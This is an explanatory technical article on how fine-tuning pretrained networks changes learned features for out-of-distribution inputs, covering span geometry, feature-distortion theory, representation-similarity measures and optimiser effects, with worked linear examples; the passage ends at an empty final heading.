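# How gradient-based training changes learned features on inputs unlike the training data

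## Features, gradient updates and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Few practitioners now start from random weights. Instead, they take a pretrained network, already trained on a large and varied dataset, and train all its weights further on a smaller dataset for their task, which is called fine-tuning. The adjustments made in fine-tuning come only from the smaller dataset, but the network uses the adjusted weights to compute its output for every input, including inputs that look nothing like that dataset.

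*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ordinary benchmarks. ResNet-50, a standard image network, was pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It then classified 98% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 82% of images from STL, which has nearly the same categories. Part of such a gap may come from how fine-tuning changes the network's internal representation of unfamiliar images, and part may have other causes.

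### A network in two parts

It helps to cut the network just before its last layer. Everything up to the cut is the feature extractor g. It takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel brightnesses) and produces a shorter list of numbers g(x), the features of x. The last layer is the head v, a list of weights as long as the list of features, and the output is

f(x) = v·g(x).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so (2, −1)·(3, 4) = 6 − 4 = 2. A classifier with ten categories has ten lists of weights in its head, and it predicts the category with the highest score. The extractor g can be arbitrarily deep and non-linear, but the head is always linear.

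There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained extractor g to a new task. Linear probing freezes g and trains only the head v, so the features of every input do not change. Fine-tuning trains v and g together. Training starts with g at its pretrained weights and v usually at random numbers or zeros, because the new task has new categories and therefore no existing head.

### One step of gradient descent

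Both procedures use gradient descent. The smallest network with both an extractor and a head takes a single number x as input. The extractor multiplies x by b, and the head multiplies the result by v, so f(x) = v·b·x. If b = 1, v = 2, and the only training example is x = 1 with target 3, the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 1.

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Raising v changes the loss at a rate of 2 × (output − target) × b × x = −2. Raising b changes it at a rate of 2 × (output − target) × v × x = −4. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, v becomes 2.1 and b becomes 1.2, the output rises to 2.52 and the loss falls to about 0.23. Real training averages the slopes over a batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times, but it is otherwise the same kind of process.

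The update also changes the feature at x = 5, an input that was not used to compute it, from 5 to 6, and the output from 10 to 12.6. Linear probing would have left b at 1 and the feature at 5, and the output would have risen only to 10.5. In this tiny network, the update changes the feature of every input except zero, because all inputs lie on one line. With more input coordinates, the update can leave the features of some nonzero inputs unchanged, and geometry determines which ones.

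### Span and right angles

An input with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 0). Stretching, shrinking, flipping and adding these arrows can reach every point on the horizontal axis and no others, so that axis is their span. The vertical axis is the orthogonal complement of the span. Every arrow on it is at a right angle to every training input, so their inner product is zero, as in (3, 0)·(0, 2) = 0. Any input splits into a part in the span and a part in the complement. For example, (4, 3) splits into (4, 0) and (0, 3).

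The same split works in thousands of dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input coordinates, training data that span about 5,000 directions, and 100 features as typical sizes for their theory. The complement would then contain about half of the input dimensions. The split matters because a gradient step on a linear extractor does not change the features of inputs in the complement.

Span has little to do with nearness or numbers. One extra training input at (1, 0.1) would make the span the whole sheet.

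### What "unlike the training data" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings in the literature, and papers slide between them.

An input can be unfamiliar because part of it lies outside the span of the training inputs, or because the training distribution rarely produces anything near it. An input can be unfamiliar in one of these senses without being unfamiliar in the other. Suppose the training inputs lie on the horizontal axis, normally distributed around the origin with a standard deviation of 1. The input (6, 0) is inside the span, but only about one draw in a billion lands that far out. The input (0, 0.1) is outside the span, even though it is close to most of the data. In the extreme case of low density, an input falls in a region where the training distribution has no probability at all, outside its support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026)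 points out that the training distribution leaves the relation between inputs and labels arbitrary in such a region, so no amount of data from that distribution could determine the correct labels there.

The third meaning is about populations. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls test data in-distribution (ID) when they follow the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. If only the mix of inputs changes and each input's label stays the same, the shift is a covariate shift. A standard example uses DomainNet, a collection of pictures of the same objects in several styles. Kumar and colleagues fine-tune on sketches and test on photographs, clip art and paintings. Such a shift need not make any single input strange. If a model is trained on nine cats for every dog and tested on nine dogs for every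 cat, the test set is OOD even though each animal in it could have come from the training set.

Benchmarks almost always define unfamiliar inputs by population, while the cleanest theory defines them by span. Inputs can come from a new population and still lie within the span of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the training images very probably span every direction in pixel space. STL photographs shrunk to the same size would then contain no new direction, but accuracy on them is still 16 points lower. For deep networks, a function called the neural tangent kernel replaces the inner product between inputs, so the span of the raw inputs is no longer the relevant one.

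A fine-tuned network has been through at least two training runs, and whether an input is ID or OOD depends on which run is meant. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used classifiers to sort two image collections into natural images and renditions (sketches, paintings, graphics). At the classifiers' strictest setting, renditions made up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images and at least 7.9%, or some 16 million, of the images in LAION-200M, a web-scraped collection used to train CLIP, a widely used model that links images to captions. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a sketch is therefore OOD for the fine-tuning run but not for pretraining. The pretraining exposure matters, because CLIP did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings when the same researchers trained it on 57 million natural images and no renditions.

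This is the normal situation in fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues explicitly assume that the pretrained features are good on both populations, plausibly because pretraining covered both. The question is then whether fine-tuning damages features the network already had, which is a separate issue from whether a network can handle wholly new inputs.

### Movement, representation and accuracy

People often conflate three questions about an out-of-distribution input: how far a gradient update moves its features, how the trained network represents it, and whether accuracy on such inputs suffers. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

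Linear probing leaves the features fixed, so changes in the features can't explain why its accuracy varies across tests. In the ten OOD tests of Kumar and colleagues, linear probes ranged from 85.1% accuracy on STL to 36.6% on satellite photographs of Africa and Europe after training on North America. Some of that spread reflects task difficulty, since the satellite task has 62 categories of land use and STL has ten of animals and vehicles. Some may also reflect how well the frozen features describe the new population.

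In Living-17, a network learns to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, and must then recognise brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning on this dataset moved the features of OOD images less than those of ID images (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average), yet OOD accuracy was lower after fine-tuning (77.8%) than with a linear probe (82.2%). The toy network above suggests how this can happen. If the feature of x = 5 had stayed at 5, the output would still have gone from 10 to 10.5, because the head changed. Kumar and colleagues use the term "feature distortion" for this uneven change, in which features change in some input directions but not in others, so that one head no longer suits both the changed and the unchanged features.

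Changing the learned features does not always reduce accuracy on new data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose creators followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could, fine-tuning reached 92.3% accuracy, while linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, reached 82.7%.

How a trained network represents an input is a separate question from how training changed that representation. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can fit its training data perfectly. In general, fitting the data does not constrain how the first layer maps input directions absent from the data. Two networks can therefore have the same features on every training input but arbitrarily different features on inputs that contain those directions, regardless of the path training took.

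### Measuring how far features moved

The obvious way to measure feature change, used for the Living-17 figures, is to run the same input through the old and new extractors and take the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two feature vectors. Whether a distance of 0.0188 is large depends on how long the feature vectors are and how far apart those of different images lie. Cosine similarity, the inner product of the two vectors divided by both their lengths, does not depend on length. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But it also misses real changes in length. If every feature doubles, the cosine stays at 1 even though every output under the old head doubles.

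Both measures react strongly to rotations of the features, which may not be meaningful changes. Rotating all feature vectors by 90 degrees in a plane moves each one by 1.41 times its length and gives a cosine of 0 between the old and new vectors, but no information is lost because the rotation can be reversed. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations preserve all inner products and distances between examples. If the head rotates with the features, the outputs also stay the same. Braun and colleagues use this freedom to keep changing a network's features without changing its input-output function.

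One remedy is to find the rotation that brings the old features closest to the new ones and measure only the remaining difference. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares this measure, called the orthogonal Procrustes distance, with others. In their theory, Kumar and colleagues similarly define the distance between two feature extractors as the smallest over all rotations. Their Living-17 experiment uses plain Euclidean distance, so a rotation common to all images would count as a change in the experiment but not in the theory.

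Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, avoids the search for a rotation. Subtract the average feature vector from each set of features. For each network, make a table of the inner products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it runs from 0 to 1. In matrix form, with the old features as the rows of X and the new ones as the rows of Y,

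CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set leaves the value alone. The weakness is that directions with large variance dominate it. Suppose the features have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and fine-tuning sets the second to zero for every input. CKA is still 0.99995. If the second coordinate carried the labels, the features have become useless.

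Retraining a probe directly tests how useful the features are. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) freeze the network before and after it learns a new task, fit the best linear classifier to each set of features using data from the old task, and compare test accuracies. Their motivating example is a network whose features only swap places, so the old classifier fails completely but a new one recovers all the lost accuracy. When they trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers, its ImageNet accuracy collapsed with the old classifier but declined much less with a refitted one.

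In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) later found the same effect at a finer level of detail. They broke image features into small recurring visual patterns and counted how many seemed to vanish after training on further tasks. A linear map fitted from the new features to the old ones recovered many of these patterns, though recovery tended to weaken as the model trained on more tasks.

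Probes also have limits. A probe needs labels and can detect only the information those labels depend on. It can also succeed when the network no longer uses that information. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one method for making an image classifier forget a category reduced the network's own accuracy on that category to zero, but a linear probe still identified it 54% of the time. Results also depend on how powerful the probe is. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) used small two-layer networks as probes on BERT, a family of language models. They also used a geometric measure, the pattern of distances between clusters of same-label words. After they fine-tuned a small BERT to tag parts of speech, the correlation between the patterns for training words and test words fell from 0.96 to 0.72, even though the test data came from the same source as the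 training data. Probe accuracy hardly reflected this large geometric change, moving only from 94.25% to 94.43%.

Three simple changes, each applied to all features at once, bring out the differences:

| Measure | Turn by 90° | Double in length | Erase a low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 × feature length | 1 × feature length | small |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 1 | near 1 for most inputs |
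| Procrustes distance (sets scaled to equal size) | 0 | 0 | small |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | near 1 |
| Retrained linear probe | accuracy unchanged | accuracy unchanged | down to chance if the labels depend on it |

Measuring ID and OOD inputs separately can also hide feature distortion. If fine-tuning rotates the features of all ID inputs by 90 degrees and leaves those of all OOD inputs unchanged, CKA between the features before and after fine-tuning is 1 on each population alone, and a probe refitted to each population separately loses nothing. But a head fitted to the rotated ID features will fail on the unrotated OOD features. Detecting this distortion requires either pooling the two populations before computing CKA or the Procrustes distance, or fitting a head on ID features and testing that same head on OOD inputs.

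## Which inputs a gradient update reaches in a linear model

The simplest feature extractor is a single matrix of weights, B, with one row per feature and one column per input coordinate. The features of an input x are Bx, so each feature is the inner product of its row with x. We can then work out in a few lines of algebra exactly how a training step changes the features of any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

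### An error signal times an input

For one training input x, the loss depends on B only through the features Bx. We write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to these features, so δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as feature i increases. The weight Bᵢⱼ contributes Bᵢⱼxⱼ to feature i, so a small increase in that weight changes feature i by xⱼ times as much, and the loss by about δᵢxⱼ times as much. The gradient with respect to B is therefore the matrix of the products δᵢxⱼ, which is the outer product δxᵀ.

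A gradient step with learning rate (step size) η turns B into B − ηδxᵀ. Applying the new matrix to any other input x′ gives

change in the features of x′ = −η (x·x′) δ.

How a gradient step changes the features of another input depends on that input only through its inner product with the training input. The step moves the features of all inputs along the same line, set by δ, and only the distance and direction along that line differ between inputs.

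Suppose the step is on the training input (1, 0) and −ηδ is (0.2, −0.1). The features of (1, 0) then change by (0.2, −0.1). Those of (0.6, 0.8), an input of the same length, change by (0.12, −0.06), which is 0.6 times as much. Those of (0, 1) do not change. The features of (5, 0) change by (1, −0.5), five times as much as those of the training input, so a step can change features more on an input far from the training data than on the data itself.

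Whether the gradient step lowers the loss on x′ depends on the label of x′. If δ′ is the list of slopes for x′, the loss on x′ changes by about −η(x·x′)(δ·δ′). It falls when the two inner products have the same sign and rises when they have opposite signs. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive the same two products for the last layer of a language model.

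The choice of loss affects only δ. For squared error with head v and target y, δ is 2(v·Bx − y)v, so the features move along the head. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that the form δxᵀ holds for any fully connected layer, where x is the layer's input. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image, so x is a patch of the image. For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, each patch contains only 27 numbers, and patches from ordinary photographs very probably span all 27 directions. Untouched directions are therefore realistic in a wide fully connected layer but unlikely in the first layer of an image network.

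### After many steps

Each example in a batch adds one outer product to the update of B, so the total change in B over training is a sum of outer products, each between some vector and a training input. If u is orthogonal to every training input, every term in the sum contributes zero to Bu, so Bu keeps its pretrained value throughout fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues start their theory from this result.

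The result is exact for steps of any size. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch, and when the head changes during training, because a changing head alters only δ. If an input has a part in the span and a part outside it, its features are the new features of the first part plus the old features of the second. For example, after training on the horizontal axis, the features of (4, 3) are four times the new features of (1, 0) plus three times the old features of (0, 1).

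Saha and colleagues use the same fact to protect what a network has already learned. After each task, they collect the inputs that each layer received and find the few directions that account for most of their squared length. During later tasks, they remove every gradient's component along those directions. These updates then barely change the layer's response to the old inputs.

### Directions that the data barely cover

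If we add the input (1, 0.1) to training data on the horizontal axis, the invariance no longer applies to any direction. But the features of (0, 1) may still hardly change for a long time.

In linear regression, the rate at which training changes the weights can be calculated exactly. The model has a weight vector w and outputs w·x for an input x. The loss is half the average squared error, and training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. We can choose perpendicular axes along which the components of the training inputs are uncorrelated. For each axis, λ is the average squared component of the inputs, which equals the variance if the data are centred on zero. The gap along an axis is the difference between the best-fitting weight and the current one.

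The gap produces an error of c × gap on a training input with component c in that direction. The outer product multiplies this error by c again, so the gap closes at an average rate of λ × gap, where λ is the average of c². At time t, a fraction exp(−λt) of the original gap remains, so training has corrected a fraction 1 − exp(−λt).

| Variance along the direction | Corrected by t = 5 | by t = 50 | by t = 500 |
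|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give t = 5. The features follow the same time course if the head stays frozen at a vector of length 1. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive the exponential decay and call the zero-variance directions a "frozen subspace". In real data, the weights may still be changing slowly along a direction that looks frozen.

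A remaining gap in the weights along a slow direction barely affects test error on familiar data. With λ = 0.01, training inputs typically have a component of about 0.1 in that direction, so the gap adds 0.01 × gap² to the average squared error on new inputs from the same distribution. For an unfamiliar input with a component of 3, the same weights give a squared error of 9 × gap², which is 900 times as much.

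Longer training closes the gap, but noisy labels make the best-fitting weight unreliable. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the expected squared error that label noise adds to the weight along each direction. In units of the noise variance divided by the number of examples, it is (1 − exp(−λt))²/λ. At t = 5 this is 0.99 for λ = 1 and 0.24 for λ = 0.01. If training continues indefinitely, the first figure rises only to 1, but the second rises to 100. Stopping early therefore limits noise in the weakly covered directions but leaves them mostly uncorrected. Directions with zero variance pick up no noise.

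The number of training examples partly determines how sharply input directions divide into covered and uncovered ones. Advani and Saxe analyse random Gaussian inputs. With half as many examples as input coordinates, half the directions have exactly zero variance and the rest have variances well above zero, so training either reaches a direction fairly quickly or never does. With equal numbers, many variances are tiny but not zero, so training reaches those directions slowly. Kumar and colleagues suggest sizes at which the training inputs span about half the input directions, which would give the clean division of the first case if the inputs were random. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patterns that alternate sharply from pixel to pixel have little variance, and slow directions are probably common.

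### Where gradient descent ends up

When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. If the only example is (1, 0) with target 2, every weight vector (2, c) fits. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (2, 0), because no step changes the second weight. From (0, 3) it ends at (2, 3). The output for (0, 1) is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, the same as before training.

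With the training inputs as the rows of X and the targets in y, gradient descent from zero reaches w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, provided no training input is a linear combination of the others. This is the only perfect fit in the span of the training inputs. It is also the shortest, because any other perfect fit adds a component perpendicular to the span, which makes it longer. From any other starting point, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest to that point. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) lists several other methods that find the same solution from zero, including SGD and gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a decaying sum of past gradients.

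In the untouched directions, the weights keep the values they had before training. These values may encode useful knowledge if the network was pretrained, but if its initial weights were random, they are noise that training will not remove. Advani and Saxe find that networks with more weights than examples therefore need small initial weights to generalise well.

### Biases and uncentred data

Most layers also have a bias, a constant added to each feature whatever the input. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. With this coordinate, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are no longer orthogonal. Their inner product is 1, while that of (1, 0, 1) with itself is 2, so a gradient step on (1, 0) changes the features of (0, 1) half as much as it changes those of (1, 0). The step leaves the features of (−1, 0) unchanged,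 because (1, 0, 1)·(−1, 0, 1) = 0.

The theorem still holds, but only for directions. If u is orthogonal to every training input, adding u to any input changes its features by the same amount as before training. Training may still shift the features themselves by the same amount for every input. The size of this shift depends on the sum of the error signals, so it may be small when half the outputs are too high and half are too low.

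Data with a non-zero average have a similar effect even without a bias. Pixel brightnesses are never negative, so two images are orthogonal only if at least one of them is black at every pixel. If two images are static, with every pixel drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their inner product is about 75% of the inner product of either with itself. A gradient step on one image therefore changes the other's features about 75% as much as it changes its own. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel reduces the overlap to roughly zero.

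### Weight decay

Many training runs also shrink all weights slightly at every step. In AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, each step multiplies the weights by 1 minus the product of learning rate and decay strength, as *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) defines it. The loss gradient counteracts this shrinkage only along directions in the span of the training inputs, so the pretrained features along untouched directions fade towards zero.

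How much weight decay shrinks a feature that the gradient doesn't reach depends on the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps remove 63% of the feature. With values more typical of careful fine-tuning, 0.00001 and 0.01, the same number of steps removes only 0.1%.

Weight decay and early stopping have similar effects on a model whose weights start at zero. Ali and colleagues compare gradient flow with ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights. With the ridge penalty set to 1/t, the share that ridge regression corrects is λ/(λ + 1/t). At t = 5, ridge regression corrects 83% for λ = 1 and 5% for λ = 0.01, while gradient flow corrects 99% and 5%. The two methods differ when training starts from pretrained weights, because early stopping leaves the untouched features at their pretrained values,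 while a penalty on length pulls them to zero. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would also keep them at those values.

### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Adam, which AdamW extends, breaks the invariance on its own. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and moves each weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, the size of the gradient cancels, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, in a direction determined by the gradient's sign.

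In a linear model with a single feature and one training input, x = (1, 0.1), a plain gradient step changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1. This leaves the feature's value on the input (−0.1, 1) unchanged, because the inner product of the two inputs is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. A sign step changes both weights equally. If each weight changes by one unit, the feature's value changes by 1.1 on the training input and by 0.9 on (−0.1, 1), which is 82% as much even though the two inputs are orthogonal.

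Further training does not undo this. Wilson and colleagues prove that Adam and two older adaptive methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, converge to a multiple of the sign pattern of Xᵀy if they start from zero and that multiple fits all the labels exactly. The example above, with label 1, meets this condition, so Adam converges to the weights (0.909, 0.909), while gradient descent converges to (0.990, 0.099). Both give an output of 1 on the training input, but on (−0.1, 1) Adam's weights give 0.82 and gradient descent's give 0.

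Such solutions can be much worse on new data. Wilson and colleagues built a dataset in which the first coordinate is the label, the next two are always 1, and each example has a few coordinates that are zero in every other example. The adaptive solution gives the first three coordinates equal weight, so on a new input the two constants outweigh the label and the model always predicts "positive". On the same data, gradient descent makes no errors as long as positive examples are not too rare. The dataset is deliberately extreme, and it shows only that this failure is possible.

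Adam preserves some of the invariance. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its weight has a gradient of zero, and Adam without weight decay does not change it. For example, if each coordinate counts one word of a vocabulary, the weights for words that never occur in the training texts keep their old values. But Adam can change the output on an input whose orthogonality to the training inputs comes from cancellation between shared coordinates, as with (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1).

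Adam also interferes with methods that protect old directions by shrinking the gradient along them. If such a method halves the gradient in a direction, Adam's divisor halves too, and the step keeps its original size. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, tested this in a language model with 256 million weights that learned eight kinds of text in sequence. Their forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the usual protection, and 9.1 when they computed the divisor from the unmodified gradient. They regard the inflated step as one cause of forgetting among several. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026), which removes old directions from the gradient before an AdamW step, accordingly does not claim exact preservation.

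### Staying in the span and forgetting

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that plain SGD forgets more than Adam, contrary to what one might expect. They pretrained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on web text, fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions or code, and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on web text. Among runs that learned the new task equally well, those using SGD forgot significantly more than those using the pretraining optimiser.

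The comparison also included Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and makes its strengths along different directions roughly equal. In a linear model, this cannot move the weights outside the span of the training inputs, because a direction with zero strength stays at zero. But weakly covered directions, which would otherwise be learned slowly, now change about as fast as strongly covered ones. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small language model and 2.1 times as much in another, at equal fine-tuning loss.

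That comparison favours AdamW, because only the Muon runs switched optimiser after pretraining. When Liu and colleagues pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Muon gave the better trade-off. They suggest that pretraining with an optimiser makes the network less sensitive to the kinds of weight change that optimiser makes, though their theoretical argument relies on simplified assumptions. The amount of pretraining data also matters, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026).

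Momentum likewise keeps a linear model inside the span if the stored gradients all come from the current run, but it can still do harm there. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models to classify sentiment and then news topics, and split each Adam update into the part from stored gradients and the part from the current one. In all 13 runs that they analysed step by step, the stored part on balance lowered the probability of the old answers, while the current part raised it. The harmful contributions came mainly from older gradients of the new task.

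None of this contradicts the linear result, which covers only the part of an input that lies outside the span. Web text and mathematics problems share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a layer that processes both probably receives inputs in largely the same directions. Most of the forgetting would then happen inside the span, where plain gradient descent can change the features as much as the new task requires.

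## Why fine-tuning a linear network can distort good features

Fine-tuning changes a linear extractor's features only along directions in the span of the training inputs, but a single head has to work with both the changed and unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can therefore do worse than linear probing on out-of-distribution inputs, even when the pretrained features are nearly ideal.

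### The premises

The theory rests on five assumptions.

1. The network is f(x) = v·Bx, with d input coordinates and k features. It trains on squared error by gradient flow.
2. One ideal extractor B\* and one ideal head v\* give the correct output for every input, ID or OOD. Pretraining has found an extractor B₀ within a distance ε of B\*.
3. The head starts at zero or at random values.
4. The training inputs span m directions, and m is less than d − k.
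5. The OOD inputs vary in every direction, including those outside the training span.

The distance in the second premise is the largest difference between the two extractors' features on any input of length 1, after rotating one set of features to match the other as closely as possible. The theory requires the rows within each matrix, B₀ and B\*, to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which fixes the scale of the features.

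### A worked example

The smallest case has two input coordinates and one feature, so the extractor is a pair of weights b = (b₁, b₂) and the head is a single number v. Suppose the correct output is 4x₁ + 4x₂ and pretraining has produced b = (1, 1), which is not scaled to length 1 so that the numbers stay simple. This feature is perfect because v = 4 gives the correct output for every input. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 4, and v starts at 0.

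Linear probing holds b at (1, 1) and raises v until the output on (1, 0) is 4. This happens at v = 4, so the network also outputs 4 on (0, 1), which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. The output on (1, 0) is v·b₁, so gradient flow moves the weights at the rates

dv/dt = 2(4 − v·b₁)·b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(4 − v·b₁)·v,

while b₂ does not move at all. Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same product, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate and their difference stays at its initial value of 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 4. Together the two conditions give v²(v² + 1) = 16, so v ≈ 1.88 and b ≈ (2.13, 1).

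The fine-tuned network is correct on (1, 0), but on (0, 1) it outputs 1.88 instead of 4. With a head of 1, the output on the training input would have been 1, a quarter of the required 4. Linear probing gets the missing factor of 4 entirely from the head, while fine-tuning gets a factor of 1.88 from the head and 2.13 from b₁. Of these two factors, only the head's also applies to (0, 1).

This is the simplest form of feature distortion. It does harm because one entry of b grew and the other did not. If both had grown by a factor of 2.13, the features would only have been larger, and a head of 1.88 would have suited every input.

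Stopping early would not help. The output on (0, 1) equals v throughout training, so it climbs from 0 to 1.88 and never comes near 4.

The starting value of the head decides how bad the result is:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | Output on (0, 1), correct value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.66 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
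| 6 | 5.95 | 0.67 | 5.95 |
| −4 | −4.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

All six networks fit the training example perfectly. In the last row, v² − b₁² = 15, so v can never be 0. The head therefore cannot change sign, and b₁ changes sign instead.

### The conserved quantity

With several features, the conserved quantity is the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ, which has one row and one column per feature. Suppose a training input x produces the error e = v·Bx − y. Gradient flow then changes v at the rate −2e·Bx and B at the rate −2e·vxᵀ. By the product rule, vvᵀ and BBᵀ both change at the rate −2e(Bx·vᵀ + v·(Bx)ᵀ), so their difference stays constant. Researchers who study linear networks call this property balancedness.

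Because of balancedness, the head cannot move far from its initial value unless the extractor changes by a matching amount, and the extractor can change only within the span of the training inputs.

The law is exact only for vanishingly small steps. In the worked example, a learning rate of 0.05 gives a final head of 1.93 instead of 1.88, so taking larger steps does little to prevent the distortion.

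### The lower bound on fine-tuning's error

Kumar and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3.3, holds at every moment of fine-tuning. Write L for the average squared error on OOD inputs and w\* for the ideal weights from input to output (w\* = B\*ᵀv\*). Then

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

The proof tracks this expression only up to a constant factor, so its shape matters more than its exact value.

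σ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. More precisely, it is the smallest average squared component that they have along any direction. If they barely enter some direction, σ is close to zero and the bound becomes very weak.

θ is the largest principal angle between two sets of directions. One is R₀, the k input directions to which the pretrained features respond. The other is the orthogonal complement of the training span. To find cos θ, take every vector of length 1 in R₀, project it onto the complement and record the shortest result. In the example, R₀ is the line through (1, 1) and the complement is the vertical axis, so cos θ is 0.71. If b had been (1, 0), cos θ would have been 0. Training on (1, 0) can only rescale such a feature, so nothing is distorted.

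In high dimensions, cos θ is unlikely to be exactly zero. For a randomly oriented training span and the sizes Kumar and colleagues suggest (10,000 input coordinates, 5,000 data directions and 100 features), their estimate gives a cos θ of roughly 0.6, ignoring logarithmic factors.

φ is the alignment error of the initial head, defined by φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|. It is zero when the head starts at v\*, and for a head that starts at zero it equals ‖v\*‖². A Gaussian random head is also misaligned with high probability, whatever its variance. Because the formula compares squares, a head that starts at −v\* has φ = 0 as well. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though the last row of the table shows a large error.

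The example shows how loose the bound is. With its features rescaled to length 1, b is (0.71, 0.71) and the ideal head is 5.66. If the OOD inputs have an average squared component of 1 in each direction, the formula, taken at face value, gives a root error of at least 0.51. The actual root error at the end of fine-tuning is 2.63.

### Why the error cannot vanish

The proof supposes that the OOD error is nearly zero at some moment and derives a contradiction.

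In directions outside the training span, the features are still the pretrained ones, which are close to ideal, so the outputs there can be right only if the head is close to v\*. This conclusion requires cos θ to be above zero. Otherwise, inputs in those directions would not activate every feature, and the head could be wrong on a feature without causing any error there.

If the features started out perfect and the head v has reached v\*, the network must give wrong outputs for some inputs inside the span. Multiplying the conserved matrix by v\* on both sides shows that (v·v\*)² − ‖Bᵀv\*‖² stays constant, so ‖Bᵀv\*‖² must now differ from ‖w\*‖² by exactly φ². Because v equals v\*, the vector Bᵀv\* contains the network's overall weights from input to output. Its length differs from that of w\*, so it can't equal w\*.

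In the worked example, a head of 4 would make the output on (0, 1) correct. But conservation would then require b₁² = 17, so the output on the training input would be about 16.5 instead of 4. Fine-tuning can fit only one of the two directions, and minimizing the training loss fits the one with training data.

The theorem guarantees error in some directions outside the span. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that a sharper proof would show error in every such direction.

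### Linear probing against fine-tuning

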